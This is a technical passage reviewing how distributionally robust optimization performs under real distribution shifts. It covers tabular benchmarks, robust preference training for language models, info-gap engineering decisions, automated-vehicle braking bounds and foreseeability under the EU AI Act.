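Researchers have tested DRO on real distribution shifts, mainly with tables of census, health and traffic records. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the largest tests. The researchers trained classifiers on data from one place or period (the source) and measured their accuracy in another (the target). The 2023 version covered five datasets, 22 methods and about 86,000 configurations, each a method with one choice of settings, such as the radius. The August 2025 version covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations.

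Liu and colleagues found that DRO had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. Implementation details, such as the type of model, affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius did. The kind of shift in the data explains part of this result.

### Why accuracy fell

Accuracy can fall because the mix of inputs changes or because the same inputs start to imply different outcomes. To separate the two causes, the researchers compare losses on inputs that both populations share. Let P be the source, Q the target, and ℓ_P(X) and ℓ_Q(X) the average losses in each on cases with inputs X. The shared distribution S gives each input a weight proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are its probabilities in the two populations. The increase in loss then splits into three parts:

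$$E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell]=\underbrace{E_S[\ell_P]-E_P[\ell_P]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{E_S[\ell_Q-\ell_P]}_{\text{relation}}+\underbrace{E_Q[\ell_Q]-E_S[\ell_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

In the running example, suppose the share of unfamiliar cases rises from 0.05 to 0.20, and automation's loss on each of them rises from 10 to 14. The average loss then rises from 0.5 to 2.8. Unfamiliar cases make up about 8.4% of the shared distribution, so the formula attributes 0.34 of the increase to harder cases and 1.96 to the new mix. Weighting the harder cases by their deployment share of 20% would instead attribute 0.80 to them, so the split is partly a matter of convention.

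In the 2023 version, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points in 169 pairs. In 87% of these, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes accounted for more than half of the fall. Liu and colleagues suggest that tables often omit variables that matter and differ between places, such as local economic conditions. They expect the relation to change less often in image recognition, because people label an image by looking at it, so the input contains most of what determines the label. To study a strong input shift, they had to create one by changing the mix of ages in the data.

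An uncertainty set that lets only the inputs vary would miss the main cause of failure in most of these pairs. Even a set that lets the relation between inputs and outcomes vary can't supply a missing variable. One classifier predicted whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year. Its accuracy was 81.7% there and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. The relation had changed most for college-educated people in fields such as management, law and education, where language matters. When the researchers added a variable for English ability, accuracy rose to 79.7% in Puerto Rico and barely changed in California, at 81.8%.

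### The model mattered more than the radius

Namkoong (2024), in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, examined 10,000 DRO models to find out which design choices matter. The models differed in type, distance, radius and how their settings were chosen. Model type had the largest effect, and tree ensembles, which combine many small decision trees, did much better than the alternatives. The effect of the uncertainty set varied by prediction task. DRO was unreliable even when judged by accuracy in the worst state, which is closer to what DRO is meant to protect.

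Part of the problem was that the worst-case distributions did not resemble any real target. In one experiment, the researchers trained tree ensembles to predict who had public health insurance, using the worst-case distribution from a KL ball as training data. Accuracy in the worst of 50 target states improved, but overall accuracy across the targets fell sharply.

These results suggest that designers gain little from tuning the radius very finely, though researchers have tried. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), for example, lists 117 candidate radii each for KL and chi-squared balls, and 138 for Wasserstein balls. Researchers usually choose among candidates by cross-validation on source data, which works only if configurations that do well on the source also do well on the target. Liu and colleagues measured this relationship across their configurations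 using R², which is 1 if source accuracy predicts target accuracy perfectly and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

| Prediction task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
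| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Source accuracy predicted target accuracy well when mainly the inputs changed. In the Oregon test, however, it explained only 4% of the variation in target accuracy, so a slightly better cross-validation score for one radius gave little reason to expect that radius to do better after the shift.

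Liu and colleagues recommend collecting a small validation set from the target, though a small set allows only coarse tuning. With 250 labelled cases and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is 2.7 points. That is small enough to notice that one type of model is 10 points better than another, but usually too large to choose between two radii whose results differ by a single point.

However, the tests compare the accuracy of classifiers and do not check whether losses stayed within a promised limit. A designer who promises such a limit still has to justify the radius of the set, even if changing it would hardly affect the model's accuracy.

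### Earlier benchmarks, large networks and outliers

Earlier findings on the link between ordinary and shifted accuracy seemed more reassuring. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predicting sepsis, loan repayment and voting. Ordinary and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Ordinary accuracy and the change in how common each outcome was together explained 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy.

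This doesn't contradict the table above, because TableShift's figure pools all the tasks. Some tasks are harder than others both before and after a shift, which creates a trend even if ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to the best method for any one task. The 99% figure is also calculated using how common each outcome is in deployment, which a designer doesn't know beforehand.

No method in TableShift consistently beat the ordinary baselines. Robust methods could narrow the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy, but they lowered ordinary accuracy. A smaller gap can therefore be misleading. If one model's accuracy falls from 85% to 75% under shift and a robust model's falls from 78% to 74%, the robust model has the smaller gap but is less accurate in both settings.

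The DRO methods in TableShift all used neural networks, while several of the strongest baselines were tree ensembles, so the comparison partly reflects the type of model. In an earlier study of more than 340,000 configurations on eight datasets, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt also found that tree ensembles performed well for population subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness.

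Newer models have raised the standard again. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests models pretrained on many tables. In transfers between three American states, one such model, LoCalPFN, had an average accuracy of 77.8%, while three forms of DRO scored between 73.4% and 74.8%. That gap of 3 to 4 points is considerable, even though DRO isn't designed to maximize average accuracy.

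Later benchmarks cover shifts that TableShift largely left out. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) studies gradual changes over time instead of jumps between populations. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tests changes in the set of available input variables.

The radius can become irrelevant during training if a neural network is large enough to fit every training case perfectly. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, studied group DRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group, and found that simply applying it to such a network fails. The network's training loss is zero in every group, so its worst-case training loss is also zero, and it stays zero for any uncertainty set that only reweights the training cases, however large the radius. The network can still fail on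 new cases from a rare group. The paper emphasizes regularization, which discourages the network from fitting the training data too closely.

DRO can also give too much weight to outliers, because cases with wrong labels tend to have high losses. With the budgeted set described earlier, the worst-case loss is the average over a chosen share of cases with the highest losses. Suppose 2% of the training labels are wrong and those cases have the highest losses. They receive 20% of the weight when the designer averages over the worst 10% of cases, and 40% when the designer more cautiously averages over the worst 5%.

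One remedy is to discard a small share of the highest losses before finding the worst case. The designer then has to guess how many labels are wrong. If the guess is too high, the method also discards rare but genuine failures, which may be the cases robustness was meant to cover.

### What can change in preference training

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers in which a person, or another model, has marked the better one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, it calculates a margin

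$$M=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this stage, and β is a scale. The loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), so training pushes the model to favour the preferred answer more strongly than it did before.

After deployment, the prompts users send, the answers they prefer, or the proportions of different user groups may change. Some robust versions of DPO use a single uncertainty ball around the whole distribution. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) instead gives each kind of change its own uncertainty set and radius.

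| What can change | Distance | Radii tried | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of groups | Total variation | 0.01 to 0.2 | Gives more weight to groups with high losses |
| Prompts | Half the squared distance between numerical representations of prompts | 0.0001 to 0.01 | Alters each representation slightly to raise the loss |
| Preferences | Share of labels reversed | 0.001 to 0.2 | Penalizes large margins |

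The effect of the preference radius follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share ε of the labels for a pair could be the wrong way round, with ε at most ρ. The expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\log(1+e^{-M})+\varepsilon\log(1+e^{M})=\log(1+e^{-M})+\varepsilon M$$

When the margin M is positive, the worst case sets ε equal to ρ and adds a penalty of ρM. A larger margin always lowers the ordinary DPO loss, but with the penalty the loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), as long as ρ is below one half. This margin is 4.6 when ρ is 0.01 and 1.4 when ρ is 0.2, which in the standard model of preferences correspond to 99% and 80% confidence that the marked answer is better. A designer who thinks that up to a fifth of users might disagree with a label should therefore set the radius ρ to 0.2, so that the model is not trained to be more than 80% sure of the label.

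### A test with three radii

Jian and Yang tested the method on short texts about emotions. They sorted prompts and answers into six groups, then created four test conditions. In the first, the groups' shares, which had ranged from 3% to 40%, became equal. In the second, they replaced at most one word of each prompt with a synonym. In the third, the scores that determined the better answer changed from favouring mainly fear to favouring mainly anger. The fourth combined all three changes.

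They chose the radii by average accuracy on unshifted validation data, so the shifted tests did not influence the choice. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the preferred answer higher. The table shows TPO's gain over ordinary DPO in percentage points, with the shifted results averaged over the four conditions.

| Model | Average accuracy, no shift | Average accuracy, shifted | Worst group, no shift | Worst group, shifted |
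|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.1 | +2.6 | +7.3 | +4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.1 | +4.0 | +0.6 | +3.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | +1.8 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | +5.3 | +5.2 | +4.5 | +4.7 |

Training for robustness did not reduce accuracy without shift, which is unusual. For the Qwen models, average accuracy improved more under shift, as one would hope from a method meant to protect against it. For the LLaMA models, the gain was about as large, or larger, without shift. TPO therefore seems to have improved the LLaMA models' training in general, with little sign that it specifically protected them against shift.

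Other details also suggest that the gains did not come from covering the right distributions. Changing to equal group shares shifts the distribution by a total variation distance of about 0.32, but the largest group radius Jian and Yang tried was 0.2, so that test lay outside every candidate set. Even so, TPO raised the smallest model's average accuracy in this test from 81.8% to 84.6%. Under the preference shift, protecting the same model only against changed prompts gave 85.0% accuracy, while protecting it only against changed preferences gave 83.3%.

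The researchers varied one radius at a time on the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Changing the group radius had little effect. Increasing the prompt radius helped at first, then made no further difference. A moderate preference radius helped, but a large one reduced performance. Designers may therefore need to tune the preference radius more carefully than the other two.

WDPO, an existing method with a single Wasserstein ball, had less consistent results in the same tests. On the smallest Qwen model, it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points without shift and raised it by 0.9 to 1.9 points under the four shifts. On the smaller LLaMA model, it was less accurate than ordinary DPO in every condition. The effect of a set also varied between tasks in the tests on tabular data.

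TPO scored close to ordinary DPO on six general benchmarks. The main exception was an instruction-following test, where the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score rose from 75.4 to 79.6 with a preference radius of 0.005 and to 77.5 with a radius of 0.01.

Jian and Yang also reversed some of the training labels. When they chose which labels to reverse at random, a method designed for random errors did best. When they reversed the labels of the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, TPO did best at high error rates, probably because it limits the weight that training can give any label. They chose all the settings on validation data with correct labels, which a developer with corrupted data may not have.

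In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2026) apply Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared balls to a different training rule, which directly fits the difference between two answers' rewards. They report better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods on unseen mixtures of preferences. They also prove that, under favourable conditions, the error in the model's parameters shrinks as fast with more data as it does in training without robustness.

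### Reweighting parts of an answer

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply DRO within the model's answers. Their method, DRTO, builds on RTO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each token (a word or part of a word). It divides each answer into as many as eight segments, cutting where the model was unsure of the next token. Training then gives more weight to segments with high losses. The version with a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 minimizes

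$$\text{mean segment loss}+\sqrt{0.1}\times\text{standard deviation of segment losses}$$

The KL version uses a radius of 0.01. Under the small-radius approximation, this adds about 0.14 standard deviations to the mean, compared with 0.32 for the chi-squared version. The two versions therefore differ in the size of their sets as well as in the distance they use.

For the mathematics tests, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 problems.

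| Test | RTO | Chi-squared DRTO | KL DRTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 73.2% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| Same problems, with a prompt to reason in steps | 74.4% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
| Same problems in Spanish | 66.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% |

Neither version did worse than RTO on any of these tests, whereas four of the five other training methods did at least once. But the largest gain was on ordinary school arithmetic, the test closest to the training data, and the gains in Spanish were small. The set contains only reweighted segments of answers to the training prompts, so it could not include Spanish questions at any radius.

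Jin and colleagues used the same two radii for mathematics and programming. They do not explain how they chose these radii or report results for other values, so it is unclear whether the shifted tests influenced the choice or how the gains depend on it. They ran each configuration once. The competition test has 500 problems, so the KL version's gain of 0.8 points amounts to four problems, which could easily be due to chance.

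DRTO and RTO also differed in more than the loss. In the mathematics tests, DRTO generated twice as many answers per round as RTO and began with half the penalty for departing from the original model. These settings could explain some of the improvement, and they are the kind of implementation detail that mattered most in the tabular studies.

The size of the gains also depends on the baseline. In programming tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, KL DRTO scored 70.2% on a set of short Python tasks, compared with 60.6% for RTO and 69.4% for ordinary supervised training on example solutions. On newer competition problems, KL DRTO and supervised training both scored 40.5%. On a third programming test, KL DRTO scored 2.4 points lower than RTO, while the chi-squared version scored 0.6 points higher than RTO, a difference of one problem out of 164.

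To measure how much accuracy is lost when there is no shift, Jin and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same collection of school arithmetic problems. RTO scored 80.2%, the KL version 80.1% and the chi-squared version 79.8%, so the loss was small at these radii. The KL and chi-squared versions took 16% to 17% longer to train.

### When a small change reverses a majority

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, consider preferences that no single score can represent, for example because people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their model looks for a policy that loses as few comparisons as possible to any competitor, even if an adversary can change the preferences within a KL ball. Leaving out terms that keep both policies close to the original model, the objective is

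$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\nu}\;\max_{p\,:\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\hat p)\le r}\;\Pr_p(\nu\text{ beats }\pi)$$

where π is the policy, ν is its competitor, and p gives the probability that people prefer each answer to each other answer. All the pairs of answers share one budget r, so the adversary can spend it on the comparisons that hurt most.

If 55% of people prefer one answer to another, a radius of only 0.005 is enough to turn that majority into a tie. A 70% majority requires a radius of 0.087. The method therefore makes the model rely less on narrow majorities, which might come from noise or from an unusual group of annotators.

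Ahmed and colleagues leave the radius to be set by experts or users, or from statistical bounds on the error in the estimated preferences. In small simulated games, their policy did better in the worst case than the non-robust baseline on every prompt when the radius matched the size of the change in preferences. In a summarization task, language models acting as judges preferred it in five of six configurations. When preferences did not change, it performed similarly to the baseline. The simulated games show that the method works when the designer knows how far preferences will move, but they do not test whether anyone can choose the radius in advance.

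### Shifts that researchers choose and shifts that systems cause

The shifts in these tests are not a random sample of those that deployed systems meet. TableShift includes only tasks on which well-tuned ordinary models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Liu and colleagues calculated their 87% figure from pairs with large falls in performance. A designer therefore can't use the results to estimate how often a harmful shift will occur or how large the next one will be.

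Researchers can also favour a method by building the test around its assumptions. Jian and Yang's test conditions change groups, prompts and preferences, the three things TPO allows to vary. Replacing one word with a synonym is a much milder change than the arrival of users with new purposes. The language models in these experiments had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the gains would carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

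A fixed test set also leaves out how people respond to a system. Users who get poor results may leave, and those who get good results may bring harder problems. Namkoong describes an autocomplete service where such a response can widen the gap between groups over time, and cites experiments in which DRO reduced the effect.

In the running example, suppose 5% of users bring unfamiliar cases and full automation serves them badly. If a fifth of the remaining users in this group leave each month and everyone else stays, the group's share falls to about 1.4% after six months. The average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.14, although the system is no better at handling unfamiliar cases. A benchmark in which the share is fixed at 5% would not record the departures. A designer who recalculated the uncertainty set from recent data would make it smaller and have even less reason to fix the problem that drove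 those users away. To notice this, the designer would have to track how many users of each kind leave, as well as the losses of those who remain.

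## How engineers and regulators have set the bound

Engineers and regulators often have to set a bound before anyone knows how a system will behave in deployment. In some published cases, engineers take a legal limit or a budget as the target and calculate how much error each option can tolerate before missing it. In others, a rule describes the bound in words such as "reasonably foreseeable", and companies have to supply the numbers.

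### Choosing a network to detect damage

In *Robust Reliability of Neural Networks Using Information-Gap Models*, Worden, Pierce and Manson (2006) used info-gap theory to compare neural networks that detect damage to an aircraft wing from its vibrations. The uncertain quantity was the noise in the inputs, which may be very different in service than in the training data. They vibrated the wing of a Gnat, a small jet, and simulated damage by removing one of nine panels at a time. The networks had to identify the missing panel from nine numbers that summarized the vibrations.

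For each test case, the engineers replaced every input x with the interval from x − β to x + β. They then used interval arithmetic to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can produce, ending with a range for each of the nine possible answers. The worst-case rate counts a case as correct only if the range for the right answer lies entirely above all the others. The table shows the lowest and highest worst-case rates among 100 separately trained networks with the same structure.

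| Interval size (β) | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Network with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.7% | 93.6% | 71 |
| 0.01 | 67.7% | 84.8% | 74 |
| 0.02 | 38.7% | 74.6% | 74 |
| 0.05 | 3.5% | 40.1% | 93 |
| 0.10 | 0% | 9.8% | 21 |

The analysis changed which network looked best. Network 71 had the highest accuracy with exact inputs but was not the best at any positive interval size. Nor was network 85, which the engineers would have chosen by the usual method of comparing accuracy on separate validation data. A companion paper, *Evaluation of neural network robust reliability using information-gap theory* (2006), examined this wing, a simple artificial problem and a set of breast cancer records. It also found that the best network when inputs have little uncertainty is generally not the best when they have more uncertainty.

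Worden and colleagues argued that a safety-critical application may need a definite limit on misclassification, which a probability can't provide. But their limit holds only for input errors up to a given size, β, and they did not choose a value for β or set a minimum acceptable rate of correct classification. Network 74 performs better at most values of β from 0.01 to 0.03, and network 93 performs better from 0.035 to 0.07. To choose between them, an airline would have to know how large the input errors become in service.

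Interval arithmetic can also exaggerate the worst case. Suppose two parts of a network always produce the same value, between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them separately and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. The true worst-case rates may therefore be higher than those in the table, and a network can rank low only because the calculation is less exact for it.

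The engineers calculated the rates on the same test data they used to rank the 100 networks, so the highest rates are probably somewhat inflated. They did not test the networks on real damage or on an aircraft in service.

### Deciding how much contaminated soil to remove

*Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) takes its target from a regulation. It models a real site at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a spill had contaminated soil above an aquifer that supplies drinking water. The decision was how much of the contaminant to remove. Nobody knew how quickly the rest would enter the aquifer, because that depends on future rain and snowmelt.

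Let I(t) be the best estimate of the flow into the aquifer at time t, and J(t) the actual flow. The uncertainty set at horizon h contains every flow that satisfies

$$\int_0^t (J-I)^2\,ds\;\le\;h^2\int_0^t I^2\,ds$$

The target is a maximum concentration at a checkpoint 20 metres away, at all times. The worst flow in the set adds a pulse timed so that as much contaminant as possible reaches the checkpoint at once. Harp and Vesselinov derive the largest tolerable horizon:

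$$\hat h=\min_t\;\frac{C_{\text{limit}}-C(t)}{\sqrt{\int_0^t I^2\,ds\;\int_0^t g^2\,ds}}$$

C(t) is the concentration expected under the best estimate, and g describes how a short pulse of contaminant passes the checkpoint. The numerator is the room left below the limit, and the denominator is the increase in the worst-case concentration per unit of h.

By their figures, removing less than about 4% of the contaminant breaks the limit even under the best estimate. Removing 6% tolerates an error of 1%, and removing half tolerates 39%. They suggest removing between 10% and 75% if the decision makers can accept relatively high risk, and more than 75% if they can't.

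These percentages match a limit of 20 kg/m³, not the 25 kg/m³ that the paper gives. With the paper's equations and site values, the expected concentration peaks at about 21 kg/m³ if nobody removes anything, which is already below the stated limit. At 25 kg/m³, doing nothing would tolerate an error of about 12.5%, and removing half would tolerate about 52%. The analysis therefore shows how strongly the advice depends on the target, but its percentages need recalculating before anyone uses them.

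The tolerable error is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the set limits the total squared error and not its size at any moment. An h of 0.39 covers a flow that is 39% too high throughout, but it also covers a one-month burst in the tenth year that adds about three times the initial expected flow.

Harp and Vesselinov did not model the cost of removal, which typically rises steeply with the amount removed, or the risk that digging exposes workers and spreads the contaminant. They recommend plotting robustness against cost in a real application. They report no measurements taken after a clean-up, whereas Guo's investment tests, described earlier, compared the promised loss limits with later returns.

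### Buying robustness in an electricity market

Energy companies often take the target from a budget. *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems* (Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi, 2019), a review of energy studies, describes a buyer who faces an uncertain market price. The calculation gives the largest price increase at which the buyer's total cost stays within its spending limit. The buyer can raise that limit to withstand a larger increase.

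Suppose a company needs 100 megawatt-hours of electricity. It expects a market price of €50 per megawatt-hour, and a supplier offers a fixed price of €53.

| Share bought at the fixed price | Expected cost | Increase tolerated with a €5,200 budget | Increase tolerated with a €5,500 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €5,000 | 4% | 10% |
| Half | €5,150 | 2% | 14% |
| All | €5,300 | Exceeds budget | No limit |

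With a budget of €5,500, the most robust plan is to buy everything at the fixed price. This costs €300 more than the company expects to pay on the market, a price of robustness of 6%, but removes its exposure to market prices. With a budget of €5,200, the most robust plan is to buy everything on the market, because each megawatt-hour bought at the fixed price would use more than its share of the budget and leave less room for a price increase on the rest.

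A manager who cuts the budget as a precaution can therefore end up with no protection against a sudden price rise. The budget also doesn't show whether a 10% increase is likely. Majidi and colleagues consider info-gap theory's small need for data an advantage, but detailed price records exist for electricity markets, so a company can easily compare the tolerated increase with past increases.

### Foreseeable behaviour on the road

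Developers of automated vehicles have to decide which movements by other road users the vehicle should allow for. A car that allowed for every physically possible movement could hardly drive past a pedestrian, because the pedestrian might jump into the road. A 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping instead prohibits the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

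IEEE, a professional body that publishes engineering standards, tried to make the first half of that phrase more precise in its standard 2846, published in April 2022. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard lists common driving situations and the movements that a developer must put a limit on in each. For a car following another vehicle, the developer must assume a maximum rate at which the vehicle ahead can brake:

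$$\beta^{\text{lon}}(t)\;\le\;\beta^{\text{lon}}_{\max}$$

The standard doesn't give a value for the maximum. The overview describes 2846 as the only standard in its field that provides a framework for acceptable risk, but developers still have to decide how much risk is acceptable when they choose the values. The overview also cites a German regulation that does give a value, letting developers assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². That is close to the hardest braking most cars can manage on a dry road, so this bound needs little data to justify it.

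Other researchers have estimated such limits from traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit was 50 km/h. It set each bound at the highest value observed. Across 328 cases, the hardest braking by a vehicle ahead was 2.01 m/s². If the next case is exchangeable with those, the chance that it exceeds the maximum is at most 1 in 329. There were only three cases of pedestrians walking ahead of the car, so the chance of exceeding that maximum could be as high as 1 in 4. The paper acknowledges that the pedestrian bound may not be representative.

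de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, start from a rate instead. The user picks a threshold ε, the number of times per hour that events may fall outside the bounds, and solves

$$\text{events per hour}\times\Pr(\text{event outside the bounds})=\varepsilon$$

Their data came from 63 hours of driving by 20 people on a fixed route. The vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. With ε at 0.1 per hour, the bounds can leave out about 0.5% of these events, and with ε at 0.01, about 0.05%. The researchers estimated the braking limit in two ways, by fitting a smooth curve to all the events and by using extreme value theory to fit a curve to the hardest tenth of the braking.

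The effect on driving can be large. Suppose a car travels at speed v behind another at the same speed, takes ρ seconds to react, and then brakes at a rate b, while the vehicle ahead brakes at a rate a. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of

$$\text{gap}=\begin{cases}v\rho+\dfrac{v^2}{2b}-\dfrac{v^2}{2a} & \text{if } a\ge b\\[2ex]\dfrac{ab\rho^2}{2(b-a)} & \text{if } a<b \text{ and both are still moving when their speeds match}\end{cases}$$

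The table uses a speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h), a reaction time of one second and a braking rate b of 5 m/s².

| Source of the limit | Hardest braking assumed (m/s²) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value on the campus | 2.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 per hour, extreme value theory | 2.34 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 per hour, smooth curve | 3.01 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 per hour, extreme value theory | 3.36 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 per hour, smooth curve | 5.41 | 37 |
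| German regulation | 10 | 75 |

With the smooth curve, making the threshold ten times stricter increases the gap from about 4 metres to 37. The choice of method matters almost as much, since at 0.01 per hour the smooth curve leads to a gap of 37 metres and the other method to 5. They differ partly because the smooth-curve method also limits the vehicle's speed, so it divides the permitted 0.05% between speed and braking. The data can do little to settle the matter, because 63 hours of driving would contain only 0.63 events on average beyond a limit set at 0.01 per hour.

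Such events wouldn't be rare for a large fleet either. If 1,000 cars each drove 10 hours a day, they would encounter about 100 of them a day. De Gelder and Op den Camp use the two thresholds to demonstrate the method and do not argue that either is right.

To decide which collisions are preventable, they simulate a skilled and attentive driver with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds and a maximum braking rate of 6 m/s². Each run draws a new reaction time, so the same situation can end in a collision on one run and not on another. In their case study, they repeat the simulation until they are 99% sure whether the driver would crash more than half the time, or have done 100 runs. The developer is thus responsible only for events that are common enough to foresee and that a good driver could handle.

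IEEE later published a guide, 3321-2024, on choosing values for the assumptions. It covers ways to validate those values by checking whether the resulting safety model meets performance objectives (IEEE, 2025). This check is more useful than judging a braking limit in isolation because, as the table shows, a small change in the limit can have a minor or a very large effect on the gap.

The limits cover only what other people do. IEEE's *WG* page, on the working group behind the standard, says that the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car that uses a cautious limit on pedestrians' speed can therefore still hit a pedestrian it failed to detect.

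### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act applies a foreseeability test to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in employment and education. Under Article 9 (European Commission, *Article 9*), providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system's intended use poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and any that monitoring reveals after the system is on the market, and take appropriate measures to manage the risks they identify.

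Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* includes the Act's definition of intended purpose, under which the provider defines that purpose through its advertising and sales statements as well as its instructions and technical documents. If the provider of the system in the running example tells users to submit only familiar cases but advertises it as suitable for any case, unfamiliar cases are arguably part of the intended purpose. Even without the advertisement, the provider would have to consider them if it could reasonably foresee that busy staff would submit them anyway.

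The Act doesn't say how common such cases must be before they count as foreseeable. Two providers could therefore plan for different shares and choose opposite arrangements, and each would have to defend its choice. *Recital 65*, part of the Act's introductory text, calls for providers to document and justify significant decisions and to consider risks from how the system interacts with its environment. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for calibrating the Act's main requirements, which suggests that lawyers also find its wording too open to apply directly.

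These obligations do not apply yet, so nobody can judge how well the test works. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the delay is meant to ensure that the standards and other support needed to clarify the rules are in place first.

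### What a number and a phrase leave to judgement

An outsider who has the data, the distance and a numerical radius can recompute the worst-case loss and check whether it stays within the promised limit. They still have to judge whether the radius is large enough and whether the distance measures the right changes. If a developer designs a system for adults and a hospital uses it on children, the developer may still have kept its promise, because the radius never covered that use.

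Under a foreseeability rule, the developer would have to explain why it didn't consider children. The rule can also cover changes that can't be measured on a common scale, such as careless use and a new type of patient. But nobody can calculate in advance exactly which changes count as foreseeable, so two competent reviewers may disagree about the same system. After an accident, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was and may blame a developer for missing something that few would have foreseen.

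A radius based on coverage shrinks as data accumulate, but monitoring under Article 9 can only add to the list of known risks, because a misuse is foreseeable once someone has reported it. The list can therefore become long and expensive to address, and someone has to decide which risks are serious enough to act on.

Developers can combine the two by describing each change in words, setting a numerical limit on it and explaining the limit. In the running example, the provider could record that it allows for q up to 0.20 because the share never exceeded 0.16 at 19 earlier sites, and that it assumes unfamiliar cases won't become harder. If q later reached 0.30, a regulator could see which assumption had failed, who made it and on what evidence.
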